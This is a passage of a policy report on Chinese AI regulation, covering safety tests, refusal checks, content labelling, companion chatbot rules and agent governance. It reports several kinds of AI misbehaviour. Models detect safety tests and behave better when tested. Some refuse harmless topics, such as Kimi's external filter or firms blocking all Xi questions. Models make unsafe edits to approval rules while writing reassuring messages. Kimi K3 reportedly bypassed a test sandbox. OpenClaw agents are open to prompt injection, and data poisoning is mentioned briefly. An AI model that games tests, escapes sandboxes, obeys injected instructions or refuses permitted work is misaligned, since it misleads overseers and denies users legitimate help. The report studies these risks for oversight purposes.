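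According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore-based laboratory Neo Research found that several leading Chinese models could detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour. If a model behaves better under test than in normal use, the test will overstate its safety even with a larger sample.

Findings from researchers outside China fit these strengths and weaknesses fairly well. Woo reports that, by some of their measures, Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer people toward self-harm. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Woo that Chinese models can be easier to "jailbreak" in English, or trick into giving dangerous information. The test probably explains some of the good results, though companies have their own reasons to avoid pornography and self-harm. The standard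 tells companies to monitor for malicious inputs, but it sets no pass mark for resisting a determined user.

### Questions the model must answer

The must-not-refuse questions are meant to stop developers from making a chatbot politically safe the easiest way, by having it refuse anything political. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. Each topic needs at least 20 questions.

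This puts pressure on developers to make sure their models give acceptable answers to questions such as whether China has human rights or whether Xi is a great leader, two examples from McMorrow and Hu. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, told them that Xi was "undoubtedly a great leader". The rule therefore limits censorship through refusals to answer, but it also encourages companies to build chatbots that repeat the official line.

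The refusal test is only a partial check on excessive filtering, mainly because it measures an average. If 20 of the 500 questions in a company's bank are about history, its model can refuse all 20, answer the rest, and still have a refusal rate of only 4 percent. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek's model refused only 2.5 percent of prompts in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, but that the refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics. The prompts did not come from the standard, so the results do not establish whether DeepSeek would pass, but they do show that a low overall rate can hide a concentration of refusals on particular topics.

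The topics are also narrow. Companies do not have to check whether their models refuse harmless questions about finance, biology or computer security. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese providers and recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08 percent. That average may understate how often investors would be refused when asking about particular companies, since three DeepSeek models all refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi.

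In the same study, the model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 financial questions sent through its maker's interface, but answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through another company's service. The filter was apparently outside the model, so a test of the model alone would miss it.

Neither version of the standard defines a refusal, so it is unclear whether an evasive reply counts as one. The China Media Project asked models from Zhipu and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Both replied with stock statements about the government's efforts to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups, and named no programme. An assessor could reasonably count these replies as answers rather than refusals.

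Companies can also tighten their filters after the test. "Once they go live, no one is watching," a developer in Shanghai told McMorrow and Hu, adding that some large models had blocked all topics related to Xi to avoid trouble. Companies have a reason to do this because a forbidden answer about Xi could bring punishment, while an unnecessary refusal usually just annoys a user. The 2025 standard requires regular monitoring after launch and a new in-house assessment after important updates, but it doesn't specify any ongoing check of how often the public service refuses harmless questions.

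### Deception, malware and weapons

The 2024 document has one sentence on the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers most. Providers were to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. They were also to focus on the risk of people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

None of this was part of the test, because the sentence is in chapter 4 and the document tells assessors to cover chapters 5 to 8. For these dangers, the document has no question bank, pass mark or definition of sufficient caution. A company could have ignored the sentence and still received a report saying that it fully met the requirements.

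The sentence was gone from the draft national standard by May 2024 and is also missing from the final text. Neither document gives a reason. The committee may have felt such risks belonged in its broader risk framework, first published in September 2024. The 2025 standard does have conventional security requirements, such as the checks for backdoors and monitoring for data theft, but these mostly protect a model from attackers and do little to protect the public from the model.

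A company could still test for some of these dangers. A request for help with a chemical weapon would fit under terrorism or harm to health, and a request for malware would fit under other illegal content, but no rule requires the company to include either.

Deception and self-replication are harder to test with a list of questions, because they are things a model does and the questions mostly test what it says. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models simulated office jobs in which harmless edits to files led up to a risky request, then checked the files instead of the models' replies. The models made the unsafe change in 44.4 percent of all cases and in 93.3 percent of the scenarios about loss of control. A model can, as the paper notes, write a safe-sounding message while weakening an approval rule, and the Chinese test would grade the message, not the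 change to the rule.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is more hopeful, and takes the standard's numerical thresholds as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on what models can do. This is partly right. China already makes companies test their models before release, and regulators are used to setting pass marks, so they could build on an existing system. But the current thresholds count unacceptable content, not how much a model could help someone write malware or whether it would resist being shut down. To measure these risks, regulators would need new tests with much lower tolerance for failure. The mandatory standard for agents now in development seems a more natural place for those tests than a list of 2,000 questions.

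## Labels on AI-generated content

The Labelling Measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The safety test examines a chatbot before launch, while the labels address what happens afterwards, when people post its answers and pictures elsewhere, often without mentioning that AI made them. The CAC, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator issued the measures jointly. An English translation is available as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

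The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and specifies details that the 2022 deep synthesis rule had left open, such as the height of the lettering on labels. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), an analysis from the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes it as China's first mandatory standard on AI.

### What people see or hear

Explicit labels are the ones a user can notice. GB 45438-2025 sets these requirements:

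| Medium | Label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or middle |
| Image | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side | Edge or corner |
| Audio | A spoken notice or a rhythm | Start, end or middle |
| Video | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side, for at least two seconds | Edge or corner of the opening picture |
| Virtual scene | Words at least 5% as tall as the shortest side | Edge or corner of the opening picture |
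| Chat window | Words that stay on screen | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background |

The label's wording must refer both to AI and to generation or synthesis, so "AI生成" ("AI-generated") is enough. The rhythm for audio is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". It is very easy to add, but presumably most listeners don't know what it means.

On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the label's lettering must be at least 54 pixels tall. The label can disappear after two seconds, though, so someone who sees only the middle of the clip could miss it. Labels on text are even easier to lose. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu's chatbot adds a disclaimer to any text that users copy, but they can delete it before pasting the text into an essay.

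Explicit labels are required only for services that might confuse or mislead the public. The standard's examples include chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, image generators and music tools, which cover most uses of generative AI.

### What goes into the file

Implicit labels are information hidden in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture or sound. They are compulsory whether or not the content could mislead anyone. The standard defines a field called "AIGC" with seven entries:

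| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company whose tool made the content |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the producer, such as a digital signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that published it |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
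| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

The label in the file does not include the user's name. Anyone who inspects the file can see which company's tool made it, but only the company could link the item number to an account.

Because the signature is optional, many labels may carry no proof that they are genuine. The Measures forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so, but a person with ordinary editing software can still change an unsigned label.

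The Measures also encourage, but do not require, digital watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content itself. In the CAC's published questions and answers, an official said that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden labels in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

### One video from tool to platform

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video celebrating his "new Maybach", according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). Wang actually owned a van, but people congratulated him and old friends called to ask for loans.

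If Wang made the same clip today with a Chinese video generator, the tool would have to put "AI-generated" in the opening picture. In the metadata, it would have to set Label to 1 and enter its own name and an item number. It would also enter that name and number temporarily in the fields for the platform. The file Wang downloads would have to contain both kinds of label.

Wang then uploads the clip to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In May 2026 the CAC ordered platforms to require users to choose a label before posting a short video, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). CCTV News' *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026) lists the six options Wang would have to choose from: fictional performance, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion and "no label needed", which viewers do not see.

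Whatever Wang chooses, Douyin must check the file. Article 6 of the Measures distinguishes three cases:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated (confirmed) |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that AI made it | The content may be AI-generated (possible) |
| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated (suspected) |

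In all three cases the platform must put a prominent notice around the video and add the result, the platform's name and an item number to the metadata. Even when a user truthfully declares that a video is AI-generated, the platform states only that it "may be". The drafters perhaps wanted to allow for mistaken or false declarations.

If Wang strips the metadata and chooses "no label needed", and Douyin's detection software misses the video, it goes up without a label. He has broken the rule that users must declare AI content themselves, but the violation might go unnoticed.

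The metadata can record only one platform. When a clip moves from Douyin to a rival platform, the new platform's entry presumably replaces the old one, so the label can identify the tool that made the clip and its latest host, but probably not every platform that carried it.

App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling documents before accepting it. According to a July 2026 CAC statement, Huawei added a special review of labels and filings to its app store.

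### Files without a visible label

Some users, such as advertisers and artists, have good reasons not to want a visible label on their content. Under Article 9, a provider may give a user a file without one if the user agreement makes clear that the user must label the content on publication and is responsible for how it is used. The hidden metadata stays in the file, and the provider must keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months.

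Some companies charge for files without a visible watermark. ByteDance's Dreamina watermarks free users' output but gives paying users clean files. 許 reports in *未落實AI生成內容標識規定 國家網信辦處罰剪映、貓箱和即夢AI* that Dreamina was one of three ByteDance products the CAC sanctioned in April 2026 for labelling failures. The Measures do not mention price, so charging for a clean file does not in itself break them. ByteDance's Dramart, a service for making short AI videos, also offers clean files but explains the legal duties that come with them. Qian found that ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 leaves out the watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

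### How much gets labelled

In the first four months, AI tools such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen labelled more than 150 billion items, and leading social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million, Xinhua reported. That is roughly one platform notice for every 680 labelled items. The gap does not measure evasion, because most chatbot answers never reach social media. Neither figure shows how much AI content is unlabelled.

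People who went looking for unlabelled videos found them easily. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* described many in February 2026, including landscapes of Chinese towns that do not exist. In early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun, Qian still found many on WeChat and Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a lifestyle app. Neither writer took a random sample, so their findings show that the rules often fail but cannot be used to estimate what share of AI-generated videos lack labels.

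The May 2026 order was meant to fix this. It extended a pilot at 12 companies to all platforms, gave them until the end of the month to add the labelling step and required them to label older videos, according to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026). When CCTV News tested the 12 pilot companies in early June, ten made the reporter choose a label, but JD and Baidu's Baijiahao let the reporter post with one click.

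Science and Technology Daily's *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置* (2026) reported that by 10 July platforms had removed 241,000 short videos for breaking the labelling rules, penalised 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. These totals cover all six options. The cases the CAC publicised involved staged scenes, such as a supposed single father delivering takeaway food with his child, and the report does not mention AI in any of them. The totals are also small compared with the more than 130 million videos uploaded each day, by Qian's figure.

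### Why labels go missing

China's labeling system relies mainly on metadata, which is easily lost. A screenshot, a change of format, an export from editing software or a re-upload to another platform can remove it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, notes the same weakness in C2PA, a metadata standard that Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok have adopted.

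People also remove labels on purpose. Xinhua's reporters found basic removal tools on sale for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services for thousands of yuan. Compulsory watermarks would make removal harder because a watermark can survive a screenshot, but strong compression or an AI tool that regenerates the picture can still damage it.

ChinaTalk found that clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular on Chinese social media but lacked metadata in the Chinese format. Chinese companies also use different formats and detection systems, so a clip labeled on one platform can go undetected on another. To reduce this problem for images, TC260 issued a guide to writing the label into JPEG, PNG and other common formats. Digital Policy Alert dates the guide to 28 August 2025, four days before the deadline. That month, Shanghai's regulator told more than 110 companies to coordinate along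 the whole content supply chain (MLex, *Chinese regulator tells Shanghai AI companies, key platforms to enforce AI-content labeling*, 2025). Li Wenlong, a law researcher at Zhejiang University, argues in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026) that this cooperation should extend across borders.

When the metadata is missing and the user has not declared the content as AI-generated, the platform has to rely on detection software and human reviewers. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors recognised 91 percent of fully AI-made images but only 55 percent of real photographs with AI edits. Detectors can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from an unfamiliar model. GB 45438-2025 sets precise requirements for label height but no minimum accuracy for detecting unlabelled AI content.

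With stricter detection, platforms also mislabel some human work as AI-generated. Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day. If people made 8 million of them and the software wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1 percent, 80,000 human posts would get an AI notice every day. Creators have complained that platforms mistook original paintings, articles and videos for AI work and then restricted or removed them, according to Jiemian's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate*. Some digital artists now livestream themselves at work to prove that they are human.

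### Protecting viewers and tracing speakers

The CAC's Q&A describes the Measures as a way to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. Viewers of a fake video of a celebrity selling medicine mainly need to know that it is AI-generated, while its maker and origin matter more to investigators.

There is a good case for giving investigators this information. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice, an item number might lead police to an account, whereas a warning label won't get the money back. A research team at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that in one cross-border investigation, labels cut the time to trace responsibility from an average of 72 hours to 12. This is a single case from a state news report, and it involved fake news, not fraud. The same team found that users' scepticism toward unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 percent. More scepticism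 would have helped Wang's friends, but it may also lead people to doubt videos that are true.

But police can also use the same item number to trace someone who made a satirical clip about an official. Article 12 requires companies to share labelling information to help combat "related" illegal and criminal activities, and the Measures do not limit this to fraud or other serious crimes. "False information" can also be interpreted broadly under Chinese law, as the safety test's list of risks shows.

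Tracing probably works best against people who make no effort to hide. A professional fraudster can buy a removal tool for 9.9 yuan or use a foreign generator, but someone who posts a joke made on a phone app will usually leave the metadata in place. Still, the extra power over speech is fairly modest, because real-name registration already helps police identify the account that posted a clip. The label mainly helps them find the clip's creator when someone else posted it.

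In a campaign announced on 30 September 2026, the CAC told platforms not to use tags such as "AI-generated" or "fictional" to evade responsibility for fake content, according to VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc chấn chỉnh việc xây dựng hình tượng giả*. This closes a loophole for scammers, who could otherwise excuse fake content by adding a small notice. Even an honest label does not make forbidden content lawful.

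Labels may become less useful to viewers as AI content becomes normal, because a notice on nearly every show does little to help anyone spot a fake news clip. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a series of very short episodes for phones, has needed a label. China released 430,000 micro-dramas in the first eight months of the year, and more than 90 percent used AI, according to Báo Mới's *430.000 phim ngắn trong 8 tháng, Trung Quốc siết quản lý*.

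Political interests may also affect which fakes get attention. ChinaTalk reported, based on one writer's impression from browsing, that AI clips mocking foreign rivals tended to circulate without much trouble, while political dissent was rare. The clips included supposed live footage of American soldiers arresting Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fake footage of a military raid can deceive people whichever government it favors, so a regulator concerned only with deception would have good reason to pursue it.

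## Rules for companion chatbots, agents and research ethics

The rules described so far mostly concern what a model writes or shows. In 2026 Chinese regulators also addressed harms beyond forbidden content, such as a teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot or a program sending its owner's files to a stranger. They issued binding rules for companion chatbots and for the ethics review of research. For AI agents, where the danger of losing control is probably greatest, they have so far relied mostly on warnings and guidance.

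### Companion chatbots

China has long limited how much time minors can spend on video games. The 2023 measures on generative AI also called for preventing addiction, but that provision gave no details and was not later enforced, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). On 27 December 2025, the CAC published a draft that applied its anti-addiction methods to AI for the first time. Chinese policy discussions had often cited the death of a Florida teenager. His mother sued the American company Character.ai, alleging that one of its characters had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the parties later settled.

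The draft set off a heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final measures followed on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. This table compares the Chinese text of the draft with a Japanese translation of the final measures by the law firm City-Yuwa.

| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
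|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users (Art. 2) | Only services with continuous emotional interaction; ordinary customer service, study and work tools are exempt (Art. 2) |
| User speaks of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the conversation; provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | Provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and alerts the contact (Art. 13) |
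| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship (Art. 12) | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other human-like services if under 14 (Art. 14) |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives (Art. 13) | Prominent risk warnings and help with questions (Art. 15) |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all of them (Art. 15) | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) |
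| Fines | None of its own (Art. 29) | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) |

AI Safety in China concluded that the regulators had removed the requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The clearest example is the requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user speaks plainly of self-harm. If one in 10,000 users did so each day on a service with five million daily users, its staff would have to step into 500 conversations a day, at all hours. Singer and Sheehan report a different objection from the scholar Jeremy Daum, who said that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final measures still require the provider to intervene, but let it choose how.

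Companies probably had more money at stake in the rule on training data. Almost all of them train their models on users' conversations, and existing standards let them do this unless a user opts out. The draft would have required users to opt in. Singer and Sheehan expected regulators to soften this requirement, and the regulators did. The remaining restriction could still cover a lot of what people tell a companion app, because Chinese privacy law treats health information as sensitive.

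The regulators also dropped the ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives. A chatbot that imitates a grandson is an obvious tool for fraud, but some lonely people might want one, and both versions of the rules encourage companionship services for the elderly.

One change went against the industry, as regulators can now fine a provider up to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to fix a violation or the case is serious, and between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. Fines of this size would barely affect a large company, but the measures also allow regulators to order a provider to stop the service, which would be a much more serious penalty.

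### Minors, distress and dependence

Article 14, the strictest part of the measures, bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other "virtual intimate relationships" for all minors, which in China means everyone under 18 (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*). The final text is looser than the draft on consent for older teenagers, however. The draft required a guardian's permission before any minor could use an emotional companionship service. A 15-year-old can now presumably talk to a virtual friend without permission, as long as the chatbot does not act as a partner or relative. Companies will have to decide when a virtual friend counts as a partner.

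Providers must also offer a mode for minors that lets parents receive risk alerts, see an overview of use, block particular characters and limit spending. They must recognise which users are minors and switch them to this mode, while protecting their privacy and giving users a way to complain. The measures don't specify how providers should do this.

Article 13 sets out two levels of response for users of any age. If a user shows extreme mood swings, the chatbot must promptly produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft required only minors and elderly people to name such a contact when registering. Article 12 of the final text directs providers to ask users in general for necessary information,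 including their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Alerting these contacts could save lives, but some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their family to know.

The measures address dependence through product design as well as warnings. A provider may not make replacing human contact or encouraging addiction a goal of its service (Article 10). It also may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer (Article 8). It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use (Article 18) and let them leave at once when they ask to (Article 19). Singer and Sheehan note that California's law on companion chatbots requires a similar reminder after three hours. The limits on design seem more important because users can easily dismiss a reminder, but they are also much harder to enforce, since a company can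 always say that it wanted to make its chatbot pleasant, not addictive.

Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when it launches a companion service or adds a companion feature. It must do the same when new technology significantly changes the service, when a risk to national security or the public interest appears, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Because launching a service is enough to require an assessment, small companies are not exempt. Banyan, the invented Guangzhou company, would need one assessment when it launched a companion app and another if the app reached either user threshold. The assessment must cover how well the service detects users in crisis, how long people use it and how old they are, none of which was in the standard chatbot test.

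The final measures ban more kinds of political content than the draft did. The draft banned content that endangers national security, harms the nation's honour or undermines ethnic unity. Article 8 of the final text adds incitement to subversion and separatism, "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past) and content contrary to the Core Socialist Values. China's first rules specifically on the psychological effects of AI also extend content control to private conversations with companion chatbots.

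### Objections to the companion rules

Most of the legal criticism has been about scope. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of the law firm Han Kun reviewed the draft and pointed out that its scope depended on the phrase "emotional interaction", which needed a clearer definition. Without one, the rules could cover nearly any chatbot, since nearly any chatbot can sound sympathetic when a user is upset.

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft standards at TC260, proposed a test with three criteria, which Singer and Sheehan describe:

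- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- What it recognises affects its answers.
- It has a "structured empathetic style".

A conversation that met two of the three would count as emotional interaction. This test would apply the rules to behaviour rather than to a type of product, so a general chatbot could come under them during one conversation and not the next. The final measures instead added the word "continuous" and a list of exempt tools. This is simpler, but the measures don't define how long an interaction must last to be continuous. TC260 has prioritised a standard on the security of companion services for 2026, which may have to define this.

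Legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) still find the final definitions unclear. They want separate duties for companies that provide a companion service directly and those that provide one indirectly. They also criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable people by a single criterion, and would add mental condition. Their criticism seems only partly right to me. An adult with severe depression gets none of the special protections for minors or the elderly, but Article 13 covers that person in a crisis.

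Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, defends the Chinese draft's general approach. Xin says American rules let adults decide what relationship they want with a machine and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and also tries to protect their real relationships. The Chinese approach can catch harms that build up slowly, but it also gives officials a say in what counts as a healthy relationship.

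### The OpenClaw warnings

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people connect to a language model and allow to work with their files, messages and websites. It spread quickly in China in early 2026, and AI Safety in China describes the warnings that several government agencies issued. On 5 February, the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March, CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned of malicious plugins, agents that misunderstand their users, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page make an agent leak data.

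A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster mascot. It warned that the software could also spread misinformation. The phrase soon had more than a million views on Rednote.

The technical worries were well founded. A national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. Another state centre found many counterfeit add-ons containing Trojans, programs that secretly give an attacker access.

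Companies still wanted to use the software. Tuya Smart, a cloud platform company, gave its whole workforce "digital employees" based on modified versions of OpenClaw and built six layers of defence around them. Liang Hongwei, an expert at Alibaba Cloud, told Xinhua that letting employees run unregulated copies at work was risky and recommended running the software in the cloud, a service that Alibaba Cloud sells.

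The warnings were not binding. In July TC260 followed them with security guidelines, also voluntary, for organisations that use agents. According to DLA Piper's summary, an organisation should give an agent only the access it needs, keep it off the open internet and decide in advance which risky operations require confirmation. When it retires the agent, it should wipe the data and cancel the agent's credentials.

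### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links the policy to "AI plus", the government's campaign to spread AI through the economy. Much of it promotes agents, and it suggests 19 areas of use, from farming to the courts. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full translation, sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

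Point 6 of the policy distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions that the agent may make by itself. A travel-booking agent, for example, might compare trains by itself but ask before paying. The policy doesn't sort decisions into these groups, so developers have to do it themselves. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, but the final say does little for users who learn of an action only after the agent has deleted files or sent money.

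Point 8 lists "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. Here the term seems to mean mainly an agent doing things its user did not want, rather than an AI escaping human control altogether. The CAC official who answered questions about the policy likewise spoke of "unauthorized operations" and "loss of behavioral control".

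Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think their American colleagues exaggerate the more extreme danger. They argue that an agent needs computing power, money and permissions, and that people can limit all of these or shut the system down. The argument is reasonable as long as the limits hold. But a sandbox is one such limit, and Outlook India reported in September that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute.

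Point 11 describes possible future regulation. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where agents are allowed and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the policy relies on companies' self-assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei and Alibaba joined a voluntary pact on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

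The policy has no penalties. According to Outlook India, it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour, but the translated text reads more like a research programme that calls for developing tools to do these things. Existing laws on data, cybersecurity and public chatbots still apply to agents.

A small part of the policy concerns content control. It states that agents should follow "mainstream societal values" and encourages content platforms to develop agents for "public opinion guidance".

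### Standards for agents

TC260's 90-page study of agents goes into more technical detail. It divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across them, with countermeasures for each, according to AI Safety in China. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would also help against a more serious loss of control.

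The study proposes eight standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. The first is a general security framework, and others cover testing, cooperation between agents and the classification of uses by risk.

Other standards work has moved ahead at the same time:

- In May the standards authorities published a seven-part series, GB/Z 185-2026, on how agents from different developers connect. It covers registering an agent's identity, checking it, and suspending or revoking it. The series is guidance, as the technology site iXBT notes.
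- A proposal at TC260's spring standards week would apply the same protection to an agent's summaries and memories as to the original data. For high-impact uses, such as critical infrastructure, two people would have to verify an action where necessary, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026).
- In late July TC260 opened a consultation on security when agents deal with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) describes its safeguards, which include identity checks and access control, as recommendations.

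The mandatory standard on agent safety would change the most. The authorities had approved the project by July, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*, and drafting had begun by September. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value for safety will depend on whether it requires tests of what agents do when they meet an obstacle, or only passwords, logs and access controls. TC260 also addressed agents in its non-binding risk framework in September, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses.

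### Ethics review of research

The Measures on generative AI exempt research and internal use, but the April 2026 rules on ethics review apply to this earlier stage. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this phrase. An institution can also send its projects to an outside service centre.

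According to DLA Piper, reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, trustworthiness, the choice of training data and measures against bias. Lawyers at Han Kun say the rules turn abstract ethical principles into procedures that institutions can carry out and others can check. But much of the detail is still missing. CAICT and another institute are planning supporting standards on matters such as risk assessment and reviewers' skills, and these will largely determine what a committee has to ask about controllability.

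Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. These projects include human-machine integration systems that strongly influence people's behaviour, emotions or health. If a companion chatbot counted as such a system, it would need both this review during development and a security assessment at launch.

An authorised service centre may carry out the first or second review of a project, but not both. This removes one conflict of interest. Another remains, because a company's own committee can conduct the first review and most projects have no second review.

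The government issued the rules on a trial basis, but they are binding. Small companies have the most reason to object, since they must now set up a committee or find a centre to do the work.

TC260 also published draft ethical guidelines for AI applications in April, which would be voluntary. According to DLA Piper, they list the weakening of human control among five categories of risk and tell developers not to build AI aimed at replacing human jobs. The guidance on jobs contrasts with China's effort to bring AI into every industry.

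## What regulators punish

These rules cover risks from pornography to agents that act against their users' wishes, but officials enforce some of them much more visibly than others. In the cases published since 2024, officials mostly acted against companies over sexual content, missing labels and missing registration, and against individuals over made-up news. None of the cases below concerns a model that helped someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, or one that escaped human control.

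### From a summons to prison

The mildest tool is the summons (*yuetan*, 约谈), a meeting at which officials tell a company what it has done wrong. They usually also order the company to correct the problem, and sometimes issue a formal warning. For more serious violations, regulators can have an app removed from app stores or make the company stop the service. Fines are the next step, followed by criminal prosecution, which the police and courts handle. Officials can skip steps or use several tools at once.

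In 2025 the cyberspace authorities summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings, fined 521 sites and platforms and closed 9,637 sites and apps, according to Cooperativa's *China establece marco jurídico en ámbito cibernético* (2026). These totals cover the whole internet and don't count AI cases separately. Fines were fairly rare, with about one for every eleven summonses.

The amended Cybersecurity Law makes the maximum fines much larger, up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq. These maximums apply when a company neglects its security duties and the consequences are especially severe. Regulators no longer have to limit the penalty for a first offense to a warning, and they can also suspend a business or freeze assets.

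There is little sign so far of large fines for AI violations. In September 2026 the CAC published ten typical cases from its recent enforcement. Six of the companies and institutions were fined, for failings such as a hacked website, stolen files, and face scans collected without consent. The two AI cases, one about missing labels and the other about a missing security assessment, ended without a fine.

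### The Qinglang campaigns

Much of the enforcement happens through campaigns that the CAC runs under the name Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). The CAC lists the problems it wants solved, and local offices and platforms report what they have removed.

A campaign on recommendation algorithms, announced in November 2024, had targets that included feeds that show people only more of the same, rigged trending lists, algorithms that hurt gig workers, and higher prices for loyal customers. Most of these are consumer and labour protection problems. In August 2025, companies in Beijing published explanations of how their recommendation algorithms work, some with mathematical formulas, according to a review of the year on Mondaq. A company that refuses to publish an explanation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, but no such fine was known, according to the review.

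The 2025 campaign on AI misuse had two phases. The first targeted problems with the tools, including unregistered models, poor control of training data and apps that "undress" people in photographs. The second targeted what people did with AI, such as spreading rumours, making pornography, impersonating others and running armies of fake commenters.

Its successor began in April 2026 and also had two phases, each targeting seven problems. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists them. Most were familiar, but the first phase added poor safety management of open-source models and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change a model's answers.

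| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts punished | Products dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
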